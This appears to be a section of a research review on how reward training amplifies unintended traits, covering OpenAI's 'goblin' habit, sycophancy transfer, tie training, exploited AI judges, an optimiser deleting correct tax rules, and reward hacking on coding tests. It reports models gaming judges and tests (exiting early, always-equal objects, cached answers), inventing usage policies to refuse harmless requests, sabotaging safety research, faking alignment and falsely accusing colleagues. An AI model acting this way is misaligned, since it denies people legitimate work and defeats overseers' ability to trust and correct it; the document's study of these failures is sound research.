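Developers might still be able to detect the trait if training cannot remove it. The proposed detector looks for answers that fall into two groups, one with higher rewards than the other. For each prompt, it samples 512 answers and represents each as a vector taken from inside a language model. It uses half of the answers to find the direction that best separates high-reward from low-reward answers, then tests whether the other half form two clusters along that direction.

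Out of 200 prompts, the detector flagged 50 for the altered model and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which was the trigger, so the detector also helped identify it. But only 44% of the flagged prompts contained the phrase, and the detector missed 44% of the prompts that did. Hahm and colleagues report a false positive rate of 56%, which is the share of alarms that were false. The usual definition is the share of clean prompts that set off an alarm, which works out to about 17%.

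That is still too many false alarms for routine use, particularly at 512 answers per prompt. Two clusters can also appear only because some ordinary answers are much better than others. The detector suits a model built to write two sharply different kinds of answer, but a trait that gradually became more common as answers improved might not produce separate clusters.

### Whether the link arises naturally

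The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers created the link between the word and quality themselves, and made it very strong by pairing the word's absence with harmful advice. They leave open whether such a link arises in standard training. The model whose "AI" answers were only slightly better is more realistic, but the researchers built it deliberately too.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for natural bundling from a study of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. For about half of the preference pairs, the developers had simply counted the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model writes better answers but is 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user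 objects.

After DPO on the full data, OLMo 3 gave in to such objections 32% of the time, up from 12%. Yet the pairs contained no explicit examples of this behaviour. Only 11 pairs, or 0.004% of the data, involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers reasonably complied. When Blank and colleagues trained on the large-model and small-model pairs alone, the rate reached 35%. Reversing the labels on those pairs lowered it to 0.6%.

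This shows that an unwanted trait can accompany quality unintentionally, and that raters may be unable to see it in any single pair. But other models wrote the answers, so this is not the loop that Hahm and colleagues describe. (OpenAI's models' habit of mentioning goblins is a case from a released product.) Using answers from a wider variety of models seems to reduce the effect. Pairs of answers from a pool of 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1, produced less than half the increase. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) likewise argues that unintended features are more likely to emerge when the answers come from only a few pairs of models.

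### Matched pairs and recorded reasons

Better labels could stop the reward model from learning the trait, but they would not be enough to stop the trait from spreading, because training with the outside reward models amplified "AI" even though those models did not give it higher scores for its own sake. The *Alignment Tampering* project page concludes that developers need to separate quality from the trait when they generate answers, label them or optimise the policy.

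One way to do this is what Moya and colleagues call tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in other respects and picks the winner at random. Quality cancels out, so training on the random labels penalises any remaining difference in reward. In the earlier example, the trait had the same weight as a unit of quality. Under the same approximation, making a quarter of the pairs ties would cut the trait's weight to half that of quality.

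Moya and colleagues tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, but in the training data, irrelevant details such as the size of the lobby almost always favored the better hotel too. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on data similar to the training data, but only 64% of the time when the irrelevant details favored the worse hotel. Adding ties raised accuracy in those conflicting cases to 87%, while accuracy on the similar data stayed at 92%.

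The method requires someone who can tell when two answers are equally good. Commenters raised this objection to *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' post about the method. One imagined a case where the labels came from quick impressions and the ties from careful review. The researchers agreed that the ties would then reduce reliance on first impressions but would not correct errors that careful review misses.

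Ties are more effective when they are chosen well. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) picked the pairs that an already trained model had scored most unequally. With 500 ties and the misleading link reversed, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for random ties. They also added emojis to answers from a real safety dataset so that safer answers usually had more of them. Selection raised accuracy on this data from 59.3% to 68.4%. The researchers controlled the misleading trait in both tests and have not yet tried the method on natural preference data.

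A related approach has produced smaller gains on existing preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes rewriting answers to exaggerate a known fault, such as padding, and labelling the rewritten versions as worse. This reduced the average mismatch between reward models and people by 6.9%, but it works only for faults that developers can identify.

Recording why an answer won supplies information that a preference alone leaves out. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour. Each preference came with the reason "the cube is larger". The method splits the reward into a part aligned with the reason and a remainder. It then trains the aligned part to explain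 the choice while keeping the remainder equal for both options.

On the picking task with the colours swapped, ordinary preference learning predicted the right choice 54% of the time, or 60% when it also learned from a second task. With reasons, accuracy was 82%, or 78% when three quarters of the reasons were missing. A simpler method that used the same reasons as an extra training signal reached only 62%, so the benefit depends on how training uses the reasons. The reasons were synthetic, always correct and about a single feature.

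For language models, *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) reports that written reasons improved performance and made training more data-efficient, but these benefits are different from removing a bundled trait. People's real reasons may also be too general to separate such a trait from the quality it is bundled with. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings by 1,396 people and found that their reasons reflected the qualities they perceived more than measured features such as length. A rater who writes "more helpful" may be sincere without knowing what made the answer seem helpful. AI judges could supply reasons more cheaply, but *R-Align* (2026) documents judges that pick the right answer and justify it with unsound reasoning.

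Developers can also build the reward from scores on named criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) finds that such a reward model is less able to learn a bias that its criteria do not cover. When the researchers fitted one to an AI judge's preferences, it rewarded sycophancy even though the judge's written principles discouraged it. Because sycophancy was one of the criteria, the researchers could see the error and penalise sycophancy. An accuracy criterion would still give higher scores to the "AI" answers from Hahm and colleagues' model if those were its only accurate answers.

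## The goblin habit in OpenAI's models

Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the word "AI" to good answers, and a similar link formed by accident at OpenAI. From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures, usually as metaphors in answers about other subjects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for playful writing and describes how it appeared in successive released models.

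### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, though it says the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

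GPT-5.4 followed in March 2026 with a much larger increase. Some users complained that the word came up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. This time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy had a system prompt that described the model as a playful, nerdy mentor and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining third, so the number of mentions per response was higher under Nerdy by a factor of

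(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A chart from OpenAI, whose figures appear in PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 for each personality.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 40 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

OpenAI argued that a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. The uneven spread is suggestive at best, because a fashionable metaphor would also turn up most often where the prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI had to look at the training to rule out these explanations.

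### Comparing answers to the same task

During reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same task, and each is scored. With help from Codex, OpenAI compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of other answers to the same task. Keeping the task fixed matters because a request for a dungeon adventure makes goblins more likely, and answers to it might also score higher for unrelated reasons.

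The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher or how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with the creature answers scoring higher in 16. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more of 21 would favor the creature answers only 1.3% of the time. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, provided the datasets were reasonably independent.

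The audit does not show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or only the playfulness it was meant to encourage, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout. Scoring versions of the same answer that differed only in that word would have separated the two effects. By Shapira and colleagues' condition, however, the habit grows in either case.

### Spread to prompts that earned no reward

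OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But it found that goblin mentions rose over the course of training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For instance, if mentions went from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.02% to 0.08% without it.

The closed-form solution for the KL-penalised policy does not predict this. It treats every prompt separately, so a prompt that earns no reward for goblins keeps its original rate. A real model, however, uses the same parameters for all prompts. Suppose that the log-odds of mentioning a goblin are the sum of a general tendency, which applies everywhere, and an extra tendency that the Nerdy prompt switches on:

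log-odds with the Nerdy prompt = general + extra

log-odds without it = general

A reward under the Nerdy prompt pushes both terms up, because raising either one increases the reward. If training adds 1 to each, the odds rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, with the prompt and by a factor of e, or 2.7, without it. If a rare word's frequency grew by the same factor with and without the prompt, nearly all the change would be in the general tendency.

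The released models show a less even pattern. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under the default personality. OpenAI does not reconcile the two sets of figures. They measure different things, since the models went through other training before release and users who choose different personalities ask for different things. A prompt that calls for efficient or professional answers presumably also discourages creature metaphors, whatever the model's general tendency.

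In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment based on the incident. They had a small model mention a goblin in every answer to a set of ordinary questions, then fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate those answers. They trained each model with a single system prompt. One of these prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

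Training under that line alone hardly spread the habit to other prompts. The rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others. The outcome changed when the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, as these averages over three training prompts show.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the later training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
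|---|---|---|
| With the later prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with the later prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the last row, the second stage of training raised mentions from 46.4% to 68.0% under prompts it never used. To explain this, Zhao and colleagues suppose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default would change the default too, so the behaviour would spread to other prompts. If the persona were more distant, the change would stay local. They measured the distance between the default and prompted personas in the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. Greater distance was associated with less spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger across four behaviours.

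These results fit OpenAI's account only if creature metaphors were already part of the model's ordinary style. Otherwise the habit should have appeared mostly under the Nerdy prompt. The comparison is limited, though, because Zhao and colleagues' models imitated answers that always contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's far larger models got a higher reward for some answers that happened to contain one.

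### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

A small preference can produce a conspicuous habit if training applies it repeatedly. Suppose that answers with the trait always score Δ more than answers without it, and that each round of training starts from the policy the last one produced. The closed-form solution then multiplies the odds of the trait by the same factor every time:

odds after k rounds = starting odds × Fᵏ, where F = exp(Δ / β)

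With F equal to e, a trait that starts at 1% reaches 2.7% after one round, 6.9% after two and 17% after three. The percentage rises by more each round, but the log-odds rise by exactly 1 each time because the preference stays the same. Use of "goblin" rose by a factor of 2.75 after GPT-5.1, which is about the same as F here, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many rounds that took.

Growth is faster if the judge's preference gets stronger over time. Suppose a developer builds each new judge from the latest policy, so a more goblin-prone policy yields a judge that rewards goblins more. In the middle column below, the log-odds rise each round by 1 + 5p instead of 1, where p is the share of answers with the trait at the start of the round. The last column shows what happens if the developer removes the reward after two rounds and later training neither favours nor penalises the trait.

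| Rounds | Constant preference | Preference grows with the habit | Reward removed after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 17% | 27% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 36% | 80% | 6.9% |

For the first two rounds, the constant and growing preferences give almost the same result, so a developer who had only the mention rates of two or three models could not tell the two preferences apart. Persistence is easier to recognise, but only if the developer knows when the reward stopped. A trait that persists can look like a new fault if nobody checked for it before.

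The calculation assumes that each round continues from the last policy. A company that starts a new model from scratch would lose the habit, unless something carried it across. Reused outputs could do that. Developers often use a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which the next model learns to imitate them. If a fraction m of those examples comes from the previous model, and the rest show the trait at its original rate p₀, the new model starts at roughly m·p + (1 − m)·p₀. While the trait is rare, a round with the same reward then takes it to about

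next rate = F · (m·p + (1 − m)·p₀)

With p₀ at 1% and F equal to e, a model trained without reused outputs always ends at 2.7%. If a fifth of the examples are reused, the rate rises over several generations and settles at about 4.5%. If half are reused, each generation amplifies the habit more than the clean examples dilute it, and the rate climbs to about 44% before leveling off. The 4.5% and 44% figures use the exact odds, not the approximation. The reused fraction m that separates these two outcomes is 1/F, or 37%.

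Training a second model on the first model's outputs gives it more of the trait than it would otherwise have had, so the error reinforces itself even though the reward gap never changes. Developers can add to this effect if they score the first model's answers with the same faulty reward and keep only the highest-scoring ones as examples, because the trait is then more common in the data used to train the next model.

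### What OpenAI showed about the loop

OpenAI describes a feedback loop of this kind. Rewarding a playful style also rewards some answers that contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Those outputs are then used as fine-tuning examples, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic.

The evidence for the start of the loop is good. The audit found that the reward scored creature language higher, and the tracking showed mentions rising during training, including where the reward did not apply. There is also direct evidence that creature language got into later data, since OpenAI found many fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". A further search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

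But finding the words in the data does not show how much they contributed. OpenAI does not say what share of the examples contained them, or how often such words would appear in examples that no model had written. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4, even in comparisons that left out Nerdy. The loop could explain this increase, but GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been acting on it directly. In that case, the habit would have grown even without reused outputs.

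OpenAI could have separated these explanations by training two copies of a model with the faulty reward switched off and removing the creature examples from only one copy's data. If the other copy then mentioned creatures more often, the difference would measure the effect of reuse. OpenAI published no such experiment, and says only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a rewarded tic, especially when developers reuse the outputs. Zhao and colleagues make this more plausible by showing that persona training spreads the habit further when the model has already learned it without a persona prompt. But they did not train a model on the outputs of an earlier reward-trained model, which is the step in dispute.

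So the incident is strong evidence that a faulty reward amplified a trait and that the trait spread beyond the rewarded prompts. It is weaker evidence that the trait reinforced itself. There is no sign that the extra reward for mentioning goblins grew as the models used the word more.

### Remedies and the delay in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4's reasoning version dropped. The retirement changed which prompts users could select, but not the model's weights. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

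These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's employees began testing it in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately. The company added an instruction that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless the user's question clearly calls for it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

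PC Gamer calls this a "band aid solution" that leaves the root cause in place. That is fair for GPT-5.5, whose weights still carry the tendency. Such an instruction can leave a trained behavior partly in place. Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to accept every harmful request, then added a system prompt telling it to refuse them. Acceptance fell from 100% to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the model without that training under the same prompt. The criticism is less fair to OpenAI's other changes, which address the cause, although the company gave no figures for a model trained after it made them.

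Filtering by word removes only the creatures on the list, but a reward that gave higher scores to whimsical metaphors in general could have promoted other creatures too. Removing the reward prevents those as well, at least in models that have not already learned them from old outputs.

Zhao and colleagues tried to confine a trait to one prompt during training by penalising any change in the model's behaviour with no system prompt, measured as KL divergence from the original model. After goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in the smaller model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in the larger. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. This seems a sensible trade for a personality feature, since only the people who choose it are supposed to get its style. But the penalty preserves whatever the original model does, so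 it would also preserve a habit inherited from earlier training.

### Why a goblin was easy to trace

The fault was unusually easy to detect because a text search finds every "goblin", and the word is rare enough in ordinary answers for a rise to stand out. OpenAI could use the same search to sort training outputs into two groups for its audit and to find affected examples in the data. Users and employees could also notice the habit without any tools.

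Even so, outsiders struggled to diagnose the habit. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin mode 24 hours later* tested five models with short questions, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post took this as evidence against a training artefact and leaned towards a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. Context did matter, but one-word answers leave no room for metaphors, and ten samples can easily miss a rare word. If one answer in a hundred mentions goblins, ten answers will all lack them about 90% of the time.

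OpenAI took several months to find the cause, even with complete access. It measured the first increase in the use of "goblin" in November, but by the time it found the cause, GPT-5.4 had come out and GPT-5.5 was in training. Nobody had much reason to follow up on the increase sooner, because the word was harmless.

*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the incident, argues that OpenAI noticed the fault only because it "compressed into a single noun". It predicts that most such leaks will be less visible, such as a shift in how a model frames ambiguous questions, how confident it sounds or how often it uses a tool. The essay has no data on how common these are, so its claim that they far outnumber the visible cases is a guess. But its point about detection is sound, as some simple arithmetic shows.

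Suppose a subtle bias affects 0.1% of answers and then rises by 175%, as "goblin" did, to 0.275%. No text search can find it, so the developer uses a classifier that catches 90% of biased answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Although the bias nearly triples, the share of flagged answers rises only from 5.09% to 5.23%, a relative increase of 3% that a slight change in users' questions could also cause. The audit of rewards would have the same problem, since nearly all the answers in the "biased" group would be wrongly flagged.

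The reward's preference can itself be very faint. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models on scores from judges that had a hidden preference, such as a liking for a particular animal. They scored each output with two judges that had different preferences, and split the reward into the part the judges shared and the part on which they differed:

r = c + α·s

Here c is the average of the two scores and s is half their difference. When α was 1, the model was trained on the original reward and picked up the judge's preference. Setting α to 0 removed s and stopped the transfer, even though s made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. The shared part, c, still taught the model the format of the task and changed its behaviour. A developer who watched the total reward would see mostly c, and would have no specific word to search for.

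## Faulty tests and automated judges

Human raters get tired, favour answers that agree with them and miss errors, so developers often replace them with an AI judge or a program that checks answers, for instance by running code against unit tests or comparing a final number with an answer key. Wang and colleagues describe using an AI judge as optimising towards one model's approximation of human values, and program checks as objective but narrow. Both still depend on labels, tests and scripts that people wrote, and these can be wrong.

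### How a reversed label deleted a tax rule

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running systems that improve AI agents automatically, mostly agents that review contracts. These systems never change a model's weights. A language model acting as optimiser rewrites the agent's instructions, the system runs the agent on a set of test cases, and the new instructions stay if the pass rate does not fall. Repeated selection supplies the optimisation pressure. In one case it removed correct rules:

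1. Contract reviewers recorded whether each clause broke the rules and wrote a comment explaining why.
2. Software turned these records into labels by looking for a particular string in the metadata. If the string was missing, the label defaulted to "no violation", whatever the comment said.
3. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the software labelled it compliant.
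4. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses. The AI judge compared this with the label and marked it as a false alarm.
5. The optimiser treated the false alarm as the fault to repair, and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt.

The agent now matched the labels more closely but did its job worse. The AI judge had applied the label faithfully, so a person or program using the same answer key would have made the same mistake.

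A single wrong label can lead the system to delete correct rules when few cases test them. Suppose an agent passes 12 of 17 cases, and the only case about tax is mislabelled. Deleting the tax rules makes the agent pass that case, which raises its pass rate from 71% to 76%. With two more tax cases, both correctly labelled and both passed, the deletion would gain one case and lose two, so the system would reject it. Most of Wahi's test suites had fewer than 20 cases.

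### Other faults and the fixed checks

Wahi lists eleven kinds of fault, and in several the judge itself was wrong. One judge gave a service that never released its memory 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another judge failed an agent for overlooking a stray semicolon, although the agent had correctly flagged an illegal three-year term in the same clause.

Optimisers and agents also found weaknesses that nobody had pointed out to them. One optimiser made its agent open every explanation with vocabulary the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects. Agents with access to files found cached answers and passed all 47 cases in a suite. Without that access, they passed 68.1%.

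In an early prototype, the optimiser was meant to improve a judge of code quality but replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring script silently entered a 3 for everything. The system then promoted the placeholder rubric because a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings had been, reducing the average error from 0.96 to 0.92.

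Rewriting this judge's rubric four times did not improve its agreement with the reference scores. Asking for the reasons before the score, with the rubric unchanged, raised exact agreement from 23 of the 54 code repositories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). That is only three more than with the original prompt, and each figure comes from a single run. Of the 54 reference scores, 39 came from a model calibrated on human scores rather than from human experts.

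Wahi concludes that fixed rules should make the decisions, with an AI judge only advising. In the resulting system, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts changes and a third reviews them, but none can apply a change. Before the review, a program rejects any change that adds more than one example or any instruction to read files or run commands. It normally also rejects changes that edit more than two instructions, and it checks that the prompt still produces output in the agreed format. The reviewing model cannot overrule a rejection. Agents run without access to old results, and larger test suites include cases hidden from the models that propose changes. Each suite also contains a "canary", a case that no honest analysis can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

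Wahi counts the 13 rejections or reversals logged in about 50 rounds as bad changes that never took effect. That count is generous. It includes the empty rubric, which by Wahi's account the system promoted and a person caught. Two more followed the optimiser's written instructions but broke a stricter limit that the optimiser was never given. Six were approved by the reviewing model and then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

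These checks would probably not have prevented the deletion of the tax rules. The deletion could pass as a small edit, and it raised the measured pass rate, which the system uses to choose what to keep. Hidden cases would have helped only if their labels were right, and the same software had produced those labels. Comparing a sample of labels with the reviewers' comments would have been a more direct safeguard.

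Wahi's experience covers ten suites of 9 to 100 cases, one family of models and internal systems that nobody else can rerun. The paper warns against inferring how common each fault is. Its best evidence of real improvement comes from the largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones. But the gain on the hidden cases amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case. The mechanism generalises better than the numbers, because any system that keeps whatever scores highest can delete a correct rule in the same way.

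### Training models against AI judges

Controlled experiments show the same divergence when training does change the weights. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems. The judges received each problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters after 150 steps.

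| Source of reward | Share of answers the judge accepts | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers, but none of the judges in the study produced a detectable gain in accuracy. In a larger test, the control, training on correct answers, raised this policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. It did not detectably help a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, so the control is less informative for that policy. The wrong answers were usually fluent. In one, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and the largest of the three judges accepted it.

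Giving the judge the correct answer does not close the gap. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges that compare a response with a reference answer. One of them, a model trained for this task, accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems. To predict which flaw a policy will exploit first, Lyu and colleagues calculate its exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

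With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. One that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about twice. The policy should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the second has a higher pass rate. In the 12 main runs where a policy exploited its judge, the pattern with the highest exposure always came first, while the pattern with the highest pass rate came first in only six.

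The researchers had planted these patterns through fine-tuning. The original policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and policies without planted patterns never exploited the judge within 300 steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores several answers to the same problem, then weights each answer by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, a rewarded answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one rewarded, but 0.54 if six are rewarded. On a hard problem, a meaningless string that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer, so training reinforces it strongly.

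In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a gold judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b. Judges that scored directly led to reward hacking at every size up to 14 billion parameters. When the judges had also learned the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring, the policies' gold scores kept rising.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that one policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and append a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge still gave these outputs high scores after the researchers added rules against the trick to the judge's instructions. On a public benchmark for creative writing, GPT-4.1 picked this policy's outputs over those of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. The earlier caution about gold models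 applies here too, because the rising gold scores did not reflect better answers.

### A model that grades itself by majority vote

Some methods need no separate judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 answers to each maths problem. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every response that matched it. On two of three training sets, this roughly equalled the best results of training on true answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers continued to help.

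*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model whose reward jumped as its accuracy fell, because it had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. In one case, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It received full reward because all its other attempts had also ended in 0.

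The early success needs explaining too. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, majority-vote training converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. But real training updates one set of parameters from many problems at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, show that wrong labels do little harm if their errors point in unrelated directions. Suppose each label is flipped with probability ε, independently of everything else. A response whose true reward r is 0 or 1 then has an expected reward of

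(1 − ε)·r + ε·(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·r

Subtracting the group average during training removes the constant ε. With 30% of labels flipped, the expected update has the same direction but is only 40% as large. The remaining random errors partly cancel, so over 256 problems, unrelated errors grow only 16-fold while a shared signal grows 256-fold.

Across five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. Flipping up to 30% of true labels at random preserved that direction, but flipping the same share by a single rule based on response length destroyed it. The software in the tax case also followed a single rule, since it could only turn violations into non-violations. Wilson and colleagues caution that their result is local, and training on true answers still performed better in the end.

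Majority voting can make an error self-reinforcing, because the model's own answers determine the labels it is trained on. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers and the model gives the wrong one 55% of the time. A majority vote among 32 samples then picks the wrong answer about 65% of the time. If training raises the model's error rate to 65%, the vote is wrong about 94% of the time, so the next round has worse labels than the last. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. This works, but it requires the outside check that majority voting was meant to avoid.

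AI judges do not always favour their own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight preferred their own outputs, nine preferred others' and three showed almost no bias.

### Learning to cheat on coding tests

A unit test does not depend on a judge's taste in prose, but a model that writes code may be able to interfere with the test. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) studies what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the study's design at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it second-hand in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

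Anthropic first made sure the model knew about three shortcuts. A program could exit before the tests ran, return an object that counted as equal to any expected answer, or add a file that interfered with the test framework. The model learned about them either from synthetic documents, such as articles and blog posts, or from hints in its prompt. Anthropic then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its production environments, where the shortcuts worked, and tested it in situations unrelated to those tasks.

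After the model learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was, although the coding tests had rewarded none of this. As with the goblin habit, training in one context changed behaviour in others, but here it affected the model's actions rather than its vocabulary.

Golechha and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the worst runs, misbehaviour averaged 4.0 to 6.4% across the tests. Models that had learned about the shortcuts from documents reached 5.7 to 12.8%, although two of the four never learned to cheat this way. Most of the increase came from one scenario, in which a model could expand its own role by falsely accusing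 a colleague. One model did so 65% of the time.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail, and described two shortcuts in the prompt. Misbehaviour in other settings rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

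### Permission in the prompt

Anthropic prevented most of this spread by telling the model during training that the shortcut was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat. A likely explanation is that a model with permission to cheat is still obeying the developer, so learning to cheat doesn't strengthen a general tendency to disregard the developer's wishes.

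Jose and Stastny replicated the effect. In one prompt, they told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The resulting models cheated, but otherwise misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model permission to reward hack in advance, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models without that training, so its stated views were a misleading guide to its behaviour. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. They suggest that the documents could not override an existing association between cheating and bad character,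 and may have strengthened it.

Permission prompts have not worked in every experiment. In the one by Golechha and colleagues, models with such prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two tests. In reply to a reader, the researchers agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw a conclusion. In a separate 2025 study, Anthropic reported that choosing an effective prompt in advance can be difficult and that longer training sometimes weakens the prompt's effect. Permission also leaves the faulty test in place, and Golechha and colleagues found that models learned to cheat fastest when the prompt encouraged it.

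### Whether the model has to know the shortcuts

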